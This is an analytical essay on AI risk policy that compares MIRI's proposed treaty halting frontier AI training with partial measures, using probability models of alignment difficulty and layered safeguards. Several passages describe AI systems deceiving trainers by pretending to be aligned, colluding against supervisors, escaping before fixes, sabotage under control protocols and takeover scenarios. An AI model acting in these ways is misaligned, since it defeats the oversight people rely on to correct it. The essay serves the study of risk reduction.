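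Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* demanded an indefinite, worldwide halt, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power used in training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. It also said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise accept military force, "or even war", against a state that refuses to stop. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, treats the danger from a single superintelligence as comparable to that of a mass thermonuclear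 exchange.

The model in all three texts is nuclear arms control backed by force, rather than an economy mobilised for war.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement puts the demand for a halt in treaty form. The United States and China would lead a coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would run inspections and update the rules, and either country could veto the body's decisions.

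The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is easier to measure in advance than the model's abilities.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer submits code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
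| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

These limits would rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, which took about three times the permitted computation. People could go on using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that were already over the limit by mid-2025, but could not extensively retrain them. The technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

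To enforce the limits, inspectors must know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into such facilities and register them. They would then update the register every 90 days, and they could not move or destroy chips without the technical body's involvement. A cluster of 16 H100s needs about a week for a run of 10²² operations and would need about two years for one of 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a single small hidden cluster would be slow.

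Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. The coalition would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and member states could then disrupt a project directly. Because the agreement treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as aimed at superintelligence, a developer could not excuse a violation by claiming a harmless purpose.

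The halt might last for decades. The drafters suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Development would then resume in a single project under global monitoring.

The drafters concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose starting with transparency measures and building up. They also point out that past arms treaties show that governments can adopt mechanisms like these, but not that the mechanisms would stop AI. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), one of the drafters, acknowledges that compliance is hard to verify, and in particular that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. Because the drafters chose to let chips survive so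 that people could keep using today's AI, a country could seize the chips on its own territory and race for superintelligence, perhaps too fast for others to respond. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was published in 2025, but they don't claim it would stay sufficient. Developers might find methods that need far less computing power, or get more out of a finished model by letting it compute longer on each problem, which limits on training would not prevent. A government that suspected a rival of running a secret project would have to decide whether to keep to the agreement or build a superintelligence first.

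### Restricting research ideas

The most contested part of the agreement forbids some research even when it uses no large computer. The drafters cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, an unmonitored training run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

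Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A new approach to AI might need so little computing power that counting chips would no longer help.

The drafters would therefore prohibit research that advances general AI or undermines verification, and allow work on specialised systems. Inspectors would check that larger permitted training runs used only approved methods. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The drafters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

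One objection is that the halt would also block the safety research needed to end it. According to *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, alignment research is nearly inseparable from research that makes AI more capable, and alignment work before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 was poor because researchers had nothing like a general AI to study. Under the agreement, researchers would still have existing models to study. But its definition of frontier methods includes training algorithms and data selection, so a new way of training safer models would need official approval before anyone could try it at scale. A commenter on *New report*, a forum post announcing the agreement, similarly complains that the agreement slows the kind of practical safety work researchers do now and so lacks a good way out of the halt.

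How much a halt would hurt alignment research depends on what alignment requires. If researchers learn mainly by working with ever stronger systems, a halt would remove their best source of evidence. If MIRI is right that the most important failures can't be found in weaker systems, researchers would lose less from a halt and benefit more from the extra time.

A second, political objection is that governments that track chips and question researchers gain powers they could abuse. The drafters admit this but reply that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This reply fits awkwardly with the rest of MIRI's case, because MIRI thinks nobody is close to building an aligned superintelligence. It should be more persuasive to readers who think alignment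 might succeed.

### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

Someone could accept these drawbacks and still ask whether another strategy would do better. Barnett and Scher, who also helped draft the agreement, compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Their ratings of the risks are below. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship.

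| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Advocates of a halt reject the US national project because it has to succeed at too many difficult things. The government would have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead into lasting dominance, and prevent anyone from using that dominance to seize power. Light regulation seems unstable to them because governments will want more control as AI gains military importance. They also expect companies to release powerful models openly, which would help terrorists develop biological weapons faster than anyone could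 develop defences.

Threats of sabotage would work only if security at AI projects kept terrorists out but still let rival governments see in and interfere. A halt is the only scenario that gives researchers time without relying on one country's dominance or on a balance of threats, and Barnett and Scher call it the most credible way to avoid extinction. They add that it is difficult to achieve and "not a complete strategy", since people must eventually decide how to resume.

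The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a drawback, separately from the risk ratings, so the ratings seem to apply to a halt already in place. A fair comparison would also include the risk from trying for a halt and failing. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of losing control as medium when AI development continues under threats of sabotage, compared with high under light regulation. They evidently think that slower development can make catastrophe less likely, not only delay it.

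### If alignment fails 60% of the time

The argument for a coordinated halt depends mostly on the claim that alignment is nearly certain to fail. The claims that there is no second try and that one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe describe what happens if alignment fails, but they don't show how likely failure is, since a first attempt might succeed.

Suppose a developer will build a superintelligence unless there is a halt, and failed alignment means catastrophe. Suppose also that a package of partial measures would halve the odds of failure, while a halt would leave a 10% risk of catastrophe. With these invented numbers, the value of the package depends heavily on the baseline risk.

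| | Baseline risk of 95% | Baseline risk of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the partial measures | 90.5% | 42.9% |
| Reduction | 4.5 points | 17.1 points |
| Rise in the chance of a halt that would reduce risk equally | 5 points | 34 points |

The last row divides the reduction by what a halt would achieve, which is 85 points in one case and 50 in the other. At a baseline of 95%, a campaign that made a halt 10 points more likely would do more good than the partial measures. At 60%, the same campaign would do less than a third as much good as they would. (Nobody has to choose between them unless pursuing one makes the other less likely.)

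A high baseline risk does not by itself show that only a halt would work. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, yet prompt vaccination after a bite almost always prevents it. MIRI also has to show that alignment would still almost certainly fail even if developers had more time, better oversight and help from AI itself.

A person could put the risk at 60% and still believe that only a halt would help. They might think there is a 60% chance that alignment is hopeless for decades and a 40% chance that it is easy, so audits and a few extra months would make no difference in either case. The baseline risk matters, but it doesn't settle the most important question, which is how far effort can reduce the risk.

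If one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, having several developers could also raise a moderate risk. If three developers each built a superintelligence, each with an independent 60% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 94%. The developers would use similar methods, so their failures would probably not be independent, and an aligned superintelligence might stop a misaligned one. To the extent that the calculation applies, it supports keeping the number of developers small, which a government could do without a halt.

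Near-certainty also matters for whether states would keep to the treaty. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they would, because no leader wants to die. They accept that a reckless state might defect if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think the evidence doesn't support such favourable odds. MIRI's treaty drafters say that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate governments. Perhaps it should, but a state willing to gamble at 5% might also gamble at 10%. If leaders come to see the danger as serious but far from certain, a halt will need more enforcement, and partial measures will look more worthwhile.

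### Reviewers who accept the danger

Several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* think AI is very dangerous but reject the book's central claim or its remedy. Buck Shlegeris once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares and now runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he expresses considerable sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he sees a gap in the book's argument because it often leaves out those conditions.

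To justify ignoring how the world may change before superintelligence arrives, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to argue either that it will arrive in a world much like the present one or that the changes won't matter. But they take no position on when it will arrive, and Shlegeris finds almost nothing in their book about why the changes wouldn't matter. Before superintelligence arrives, researchers may have spent years working with powerful but less capable AI, and may have seen it do noticeable harm. Shlegeris thinks that period offers many chances to reduce the risk, so he prefers incremental measures.

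MIRI's agreement argues that AI of roughly human ability may be too weak to solve alignment, while AI strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. *The Problem*, also from MIRI, adds that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail, because too few experts can recognise a bad proposal and too many people have an incentive to oversell their own. Both arguments bear on whether extra effort would help. But the agreement also says that using AI to automate alignment research "might work" if developers were far more cautious than they are now. It calls relying on this approach an irresponsible gamble, but does not say that it is bound to fail.

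The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar point to MIRI's Rob Bensinger in the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, somewhere from 1% to 40%, with his own estimate at the lower end. He recommends "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down when it begins to improve itself. He says someone could in principle think that the risk is only 10% and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knows nobody who holds that view.

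Bensinger answered that MIRI considers present safety work insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill replied that this doesn't explain how anyone can be so confident that all such work will be insufficient, even with help from AI and with time gained by other means. Another commenter asked how small measures could add up to a delay of several decades. They probably couldn't, but a delay that long would be necessary only if alignment takes decades, which is one of the claims MacAskill disputes.

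MacAskill also thinks that demanding a halt can do harm. If only the leading developers stopped, others could catch up, and more developers would be competing when work resumed. MIRI wants the halt to be global partly for this reason, so the objection applies mainly to halts that fall short of MIRI's standard. He also worries that the demand discredits lesser measures. He recalls a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI and dismissed it as hopeless. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a large part of the reason.

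Scott Alexander writes in *Book Review* that incrementalists expect moderate language to keep academia, industry and government willing to talk to them, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. He notes that each side sincerely holds its view and also happens to believe that its own message is more persuasive.

Clara Collier is harsher about the reasoning. In her review, *More Was Possible*, she found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier work, with premises they do not fully explain. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she says she would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She objects that the book sets out to prove that current techniques must fail, which requires more than an argument that they might.

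Bensinger conceded some of this in an exchange with Shlegeris, in the same discussion as MacAskill's comments. Shlegeris said that the weaker claims matter most for decisions, but that the book had emphasised a stronger claim without justifying it. Bensinger thought it would be smart to emphasise the weaker claims much more. He most wants people to accept that the companies are behaving recklessly, that governments should monitor computing power and that a slowdown or halt may be necessary. He considers agreement on these points far more important than whether the risk is 20% to 50% or much worse.

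This case for a halt differs from the one in the book. MIRI's agreement makes it too, calling even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The argument doesn't require near-certain failure, so most of the reviewers' objections don't defeat it. But at most it shows that weaker measures would leave too much risk, not that they would be useless.

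## How could incomplete measures lower the risk substantially?

A measure can leave AI dangerous and still prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Nobody knows how many years of safety research the problem requires, so two extra years might be just enough. An outside audit may miss a flaw that the developer's own monitoring then catches. Partial measures could therefore remove a lot of risk if safety is easier than people fear, or if several weak safeguards work well in combination. Advocates of a halt reject the assumptions behind both possibilities.

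### If nobody knows how long alignment takes

We can estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but not what it would cost to develop an economical fusion reactor or solve alignment. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) models problems like fusion and alignment by giving each one a fixed but unknown difficulty. In this model, work on a problem achieves nothing until people have spent that much time or money on it, at which point the problem is completely solved.

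When even the order of magnitude is uncertain, the model treats every doubling as equally likely to contain the answer. The problem is as likely to take between one and two years as between ten and twenty. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance that an amount z is enough is:

log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

As an invented example, suppose alignment requires between one month and 100 years (1,200 months) of lead time, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Three months would be enough with probability log 3 ÷ log 1,200, or about 15%. Two years would be enough 45% of the time, and ten years 68%. If catastrophe followed whenever developers ran out of time, a two-year lead would cut the risk from 100% to 55%, a large reduction that would still leave the world unsafe.

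Every doubling of the lead adds about 10 percentage points, whether from three months to six or from ten years to twenty. Early months therefore add the most. A fourth month adds about 4 points, while an extra month after ten years adds about a tenth of a point.

Now suppose that alignment needs at least 30 years. Any delay shorter than that, whether three months, two years or ten years, has a 0% chance of success. If the requirement is log-uniform between 30 and 100 years, a 60-year halt would have a 58% chance of success. Yudkowsky's guess of 30 years puts him close to this view. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he does not claim that any of the difficulties would defeat human scientists who had 100 years and unlimited retries. He thinks a solution exists but would take too long to find for a short delay to be enough.

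A person can also think alignment is very hard without believing in a sharp minimum. Suppose someone's best guess is that solving it would take 30 years, with a one in four chance that ten years would be enough and a one in four chance that 90 would not. The table compares this person with the other two, using a smooth bell-shaped curve for the middle column.

| Lead time | Anywhere from 1 month to 100 years | Probably about 30 years | At least 30 years |
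|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 years | 45% | 6% | 0% |
| 10 years | 68% | 25% | 0% |

The people in the last two columns might both say that alignment will take decades, yet one should expect a ten-year delay to prevent a quarter of catastrophes, and the other should expect none to be prevented.

Someone who can't decide between the first and last columns can take a weighted average of them. With equal weights, a two-year lead is worth 22 points. To value it at less than 5 points, they would have to give the last column a weight of at least about 89%. So a partial measure keeps much of its value unless people are very confident it falls short.

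### Where the model can mislead

The Global Priorities Project warns that its formula fails when part of a job has a known minimum length. Suppose researchers must watch a new kind of AI system in use for five years before they can trust it, and the rest of the problem takes anywhere from one month to 100 years. Leads of three months and two years would then be too short to help, but a ten-year lead would still be long enough 58% of the time. So a lead may need a minimum length to be useful, but that minimum can be much shorter than a permanent halt.

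The formula assumes that alignment is possible. To allow for doubt about this, one multiplies the result by the probability that alignment is possible. With a one in five chance that it is impossible, the 45% for two years becomes 36%.

If two years of work do not solve the problem, that rules out the easiest possibilities and lowers the chance that ten years in total will be enough from 68% to 41%. But doubling the time from two years to four now adds 18 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 10, because the remaining possibilities cover a narrower range. Early failure is therefore a reason both to be more pessimistic about the outcome and to want more time. This assumes that researchers can tell whether they have succeeded, which MIRI doubts because a misaligned system might pass every test.

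Alignment may also be many problems instead of one. Cotton-Barratt argues that in a field with many separate problems, whose difficulties vary over several orders of magnitude, results tend to grow with the logarithm of effort. Progress is then steady, since each doubling of effort solves some more problems. This is encouraging if each solution removes its own share of the danger, but if any one unsolved problem is enough for a catastrophe, solving half of them might gain very little.

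### How hard does alignment look?

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a diagram that places the difficulty of alignment on a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in mathematics) in between. The diagram shows that people who work on safety can disagree about this difficulty by several orders of magnitude.

The forum post *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) attempts to put numbers on the scale:

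| Problem | Estimated work in person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million |
| AI safety so far | 3,600 to 27,000 |

The post's author guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done, which would make it harder than steam engine safety but much easier than Apollo. His person-year estimates are very rough, since he got most of them from chatbots, whose answers for AI safety varied several-fold. But they give some idea of how much extra effort might matter. If 10,000 person-years of work have been done so far, and the total required is log-uniform between 15,000 and 3.5 million, then raising the work done to 100,000 person-years would have about a 35% chance of being enough. That much work is less than 3% of the effort that went into reaching the moon.

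Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks the evidence does not rule out alignment being as hard as Apollo. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but argues that developers have so far faced only easy versions of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. The misaligned behaviour researchers had found was also easy to recognise, because the models wrote down their bad reasoning. (He was writing before the break-in at Hugging Face.) Either advantage could disappear once models do work that people can't follow.

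In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the risk from three ways a model might learn dangerous goals. He gave a 5% to 10% chance that training on huge amounts of text would be a catastrophic problem by itself, and has since lowered that to between 1% and 5%. He gave a 10% to 15% chance that later training would bring out a misaligned character among the many that a model can imitate. His highest estimate, 20% to 25%, was for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where gaining money and influence helps a system succeed. He still worries most about this last danger, because companies had hardly begun such training when he wrote, so the good behaviour of today's models is little evidence about it.

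Hubinger expects developers to manage alignment if it is only as hard as the steam engine. Dickens disagrees in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Dickens fears that developers will make a comparable mistake on the way to superintelligence. Their methods might work on one model and fail on the next because of an easily fixed problem, but the new model would escape before they could fix it. Or they might know exactly how to align the model and skip the work because a competitor was close behind.

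Lead time affects Dickens's two scenarios differently. Developers who skip easy work because they are in a hurry would gain most from a few extra months. Developers who face an unforeseen problem benefit only if they can learn about the next model before building it. Hubinger wants researchers to do this by deliberately making models that are misaligned in known ways and testing their methods on them. Dickens gives what he describes as an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% risk of extinction from misalignment even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. Applying that 10% to the two-year lead in the first example raises the total risk from 55% to about 60%.

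A commenter replied that Dickens had shown only that a new problem could appear at any step, not that one was likely after many steps had gone well. This is a fair objection to the claim in Dickens's title that extinction is likely, but it doesn't affect his warning that the total amount of work is a poor measure of difficulty when some of the work must be right the first time.

### Counting improvements in odds

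Yudkowsky has proposed a way to value safety work even when success looks extremely unlikely. In 2022 he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should try to die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds counts as one bit of dignity, however small they were to begin with.

As with the halved odds in the first section, the change in probability depends on the starting point:

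| Chance of survival | Odds | Chance after the odds double | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2% | 1 point |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 67% | 17 points |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 95% | 5 points |

These points lie on an S-shaped logistic curve when log odds are plotted along the bottom and probability up the side. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%, so the same improvement in log odds lowers the risk most when the risk starts near that point.

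Yudkowsky had used this "logistic success curve" earlier, in the 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. An investor asks a security expert to advise a drone company whose boss ignores security, hoping to raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that good advice might improve the odds fivefold, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to only 200,000 to 1, and that both round to 0%. A project with a 15% chance would be worth much more effort, since it might reach 30% (multiplying the odds by about 2.4) or even 80% (multiplying them by nearly 23).

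When the chance of survival is measured in log odds, a safety measure does not have to pass a threshold to be worth something, and small improvements add up. Only seven doublings of the odds would raise a 1% chance of survival to 56%. Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic but does not expect enough improvements, and he expects most surprises to make the problem harder.

MIRI (2024) believes "nothing less" than a worldwide shutdown of frontier development will prevent destruction by misaligned AI. This is compatible with partial measures helping, if the odds start out bad enough. At a million to one against survival, measures that together improved the odds a thousandfold would still leave only about a 0.1% chance of survival.

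In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish grants for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log odds of survival. But he objects to framing this goal as "dying with dignity", which he finds depressing and demotivating. He prefers "playing to your outs", a term from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand. The disagreement matters in practice because the value of safety work depends partly on whether people keep doing it.

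Log odds are only a scale, and they don't show where on the curve humanity stands. Nor does a measure always multiply the odds by the same factor wherever one starts. It does for someone who expects alignment to take about 30 years, since doubling the lead time doubles the odds of success in the middle column of the earlier table. But for someone who thinks alignment needs at least 30 years, going from three months to ten years doesn't change the odds.

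### Success without a plan

In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky says he thinks humanity is on a steeper part of the curve. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the communities and research fields that focus on the danger stop growing and make no surprising discoveries. He compares weak safeguards to a bednet full of holes, which may still keep the person sleeping under it from catching malaria.

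Karnofsky thinks it plausible that the first AI systems of roughly human ability will be easy to align, but also plausible that they will be extremely hard to align. Companies have commercial reasons to reward the right behaviour accurately, even if they don't fear extinction. A system that has learned from vast amounts of human writing may already understand what people mean by an instruction, in which case a little more training would be enough to make it follow the intended meaning. Simple checks might help, such as training one AI system to argue that another is dangerous and having people investigate a random sample of its arguments.

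If this works, aligned systems could outnumber misaligned ones and do much of the remaining safety research. They might find a safety method that needs few resources and works on far stronger AI, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough to persuade governments to act. They might also find and patch enough security holes to contain misaligned systems. Any one of these could be enough that safety research would not have to keep pace with AI progress indefinitely.

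Karnofsky answers three common objections to this picture:

- AI might become far more powerful than its supervisors before anyone has aligned a system of human ability.
- AI of human ability might almost inevitably have ambitious goals of its own.
- A few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them, because attack is easier than defence.

He thinks each is plausible but less than 50% likely, which is compatible with a very high risk. If the three were independent, each had just under a 50% chance, and any one meant catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival would be only slightly above 12.5%. Karnofsky's claim that the chance is above 10% is therefore modest, and he makes it to show that the outcome is open.

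Some of Karnofsky's reasons are also out of date. In 2023 the most capable models had learned mostly from text, with very little training by trial and error. He found this reassuring but guessed that it would change for the worse. By late 2025 Hubinger thought companies were clearly moving towards training on long real-world tasks.

Karnofsky extended the argument in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, also from 2023. He prefers a "playbook" of separate measures to a single plan, because some success with one measure helps a little, great success helps a lot, and failure with another need not ruin everything. He doesn't think survival requires a plan the way starting a company does, since a company doesn't come into existence by itself and needs several things to go right.

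| Measure | Some success | Great success | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | More accurate training, or one convincing demonstration of a deceptive model | A cheap method that works far beyond human ability | AI may advance too fast for it |
| Standards and monitoring | Releasing a model that nobody can show to be safe becomes awkward and costly | Governments adopt the standards and enforce them abroad | Developers may game them, or careless rivals may overtake careful ones |
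| A careful, successful AI company | It pays for safety work and sets practices that others copy | It spends a lead of several months on automated safety research | It may speed up AI, and outsiders can't be sure of its leaders |
| Information security | Even a state finds it hard to steal a powerful model | A secure environment contains misaligned AI (he calls this far-fetched) | Defence against theft may be hopeless |

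In his entry for standards, Karnofsky describes how a weak measure might become a strong one. He imagines a flawed voluntary standard that forbids releasing a model with certain dangerous abilities unless outsiders have tested its security and the company has explained why it believes the model is aligned. In his scenario, once several leading companies sign up, those that refuse have more trouble attracting staff and customers, and evaluators and auditors gain experience. When a government decides to regulate, it hires these people and copies their rules, and the US might then pressure other countries to follow.

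This is a possible route, and he gives no probability for it. He discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, which is relevant to his case for supporting a careful AI company. The playbook's main strength is that it doesn't require every step to succeed.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a dangerous AI system can cause a catastrophe only by getting past three safeguards, and each fails 40% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Together they stop the system 93.6% of the time, whereas one alone would stop it 60% of the time.

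The result depends on using the measures as backups for one another. If a plan has three steps that must all work, and each again has a 40% chance of failing, the plan fails 78% of the time. Many safety plans include both backups and steps that must work. For example, a company might have two ways to notice misbehaviour, either of which is enough, but rely on managers to act on the warning in both cases. Adding a third way to notice misbehaviour would not make the managers more likely to act.

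Backups can also share a weakness. Suppose each safeguard still fails 40% of the time, but there is a 30% chance of a common cause that defeats all three, such as a company in a race neglecting its whole safety programme. Adding the second and third safeguards then lowers the risk only from 40% to about 30%, and adding more with the same weakness could not bring it below 30%. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower the risk to about 15%, whereas eliminating every other cause of failure in one safeguard would lower it by only about 0.2 percentage points.

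One example is Grossi's objection to the survival stories, that alignment and oversight may fail together. Shared causes instead help a plan in which every step is necessary, because steps that tend to succeed or fail together are more likely to all succeed than independent steps are.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how much the weaknesses of alignment techniques overlap. With ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together. Researchers can't measure where real techniques fall between these extremes because the AI systems these techniques would be used on don't exist yet. Dung and Mai instead judged whether each of seven techniques might fail under each of seven conditions.

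The techniques are:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, using principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model learns what the supervisor intended and not the supervisor's mistakes.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
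- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: people split hard tasks into pieces that weaker AI systems can do, and use the combined results to train a stronger one.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique might fail under the condition. "Cost" means that developers are unwilling or unable to fund safety or to accept a less capable product for its sake. "Leaps" are extreme or sudden gains in ability. "Deception" means that a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. "Collusion" means that AI systems work together against their supervisors. "Spillover" means that narrow training, such as on writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.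 "Checking" means that judging work is not much easier than doing it. "New settings" means that good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to other situations.

| Technique | Cost | Leaps | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
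| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The cheap techniques have almost the same weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training match in every column, and human feedback differs only because it is safe from collusion. A company that used all three might have little more than one layer of protection while believing it had three.

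Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Only poor behaviour in new settings clearly threatens both, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification also have few weaknesses, but they are expensive, so a company in a race is unlikely to choose them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might. Political measures could therefore make safeguards less likely to fail together, by funding techniques that competing companies neglect or by giving those companies time to use them.

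The table shows which weaknesses overlap but not how often techniques would fail together. "Yes" means only that a condition brings some real chance of failure, and one condition may be much more likely or more damaging than another. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it has inconsistencies. For instance, their text describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither.

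They also leave out safety tests, monitoring and government controls, which they consider promising additions because these measures work so differently from training techniques. Hubinger gives a similar reason for research on "control", which tries to make sabotage difficult for a misaligned model so that people can still get useful work from it. Control is meant to work when alignment has failed, so it is more likely to be a real backup, at least until models become too capable for it.

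### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the idea of layered defence to all kinds of dangers. Prevention keeps a disaster from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps it from reaching everyone. Extinction requires all three to fail. In an invented example where prevention fails 50% of the time, response then fails 40% of the time, and resilience then fails 20% of the time, the risk of extinction is 4%.

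Halving any of these three numbers halves the total, a point also made in the forum entry *Defense in depth*. Cutting the 20% to 10% is therefore as useful as cutting the 50% to 25%, even though the first change looks smaller. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. They add that some underlying conditions can weaken the layers without themselves posing an immediate risk of extinction. An AI arms race could do this by giving developers less time for testing and making rivals less willing to warn each other when something goes wrong.

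The scheme fits AI imperfectly. Resilience might keep some people alive after a takeover, but it wouldn't put them back in control, so it reduces the risk of extinction more than the risk of catastrophe in the wider sense. A hostile superintelligence might also search for survivors, which a pandemic doesn't do. For AI, most of the benefit of layers has to come from prevention and early response.

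### When partial measures are worth much or little

Developers can combine extra time with layered safeguards. Suppose they use a two-year lead to work on alignment, and three safeguards stand between a misaligned system and catastrophe if that work fails. Suppose also that catastrophe is certain if neither measure is in place. To get the risk of catastrophe, the table multiplies the chance that two years are too few by the chance that all three safeguards fail. This assumes that the two failures are independent and that the measures last as long as they are needed.

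| Time that alignment requires | Safeguards fail independently (6.4%) | One common cause is 30% likely | One common cause is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 1 month to 100 years | 4% | 17% | 52% |
| Probably about 30 years | 6% | 28% | 89% |
| At least 30 years | 6% | 30% | 95% |

Partial measures achieve almost nothing only in the bottom right corner, which requires believing both that two years can't be enough and that some single cause will almost certainly defeat every safeguard. If someone believes only one of these, partial measures can still lower the risk considerably. For someone who is very unsure how hard alignment is, the lead time cuts the risk roughly in half even if the safeguards are nearly useless.

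MIRI holds both beliefs because it expects a superintelligence to outwit people. That expectation is also a reason to doubt that the two chances can be multiplied, because the safeguards may fail together in the same worlds where alignment is very hard. Anyone who thinks so should expect a higher risk than the table shows. MIRI's critics can answer that the safeguards only need to hold weaker systems long enough to get useful safety research from them, which is much easier.

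Partial measures can also be worth little because the risk is already low. If the risk without them is 5% instead of 100%, every figure in the table is a twentieth as large, and even the best combination removes less than 5 percentage points. That reduction could still justify an audit law that imposes little burden, but it would be a weaker argument for giving up a two-year lead.

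## When does a temporary or one-sided measure fail?

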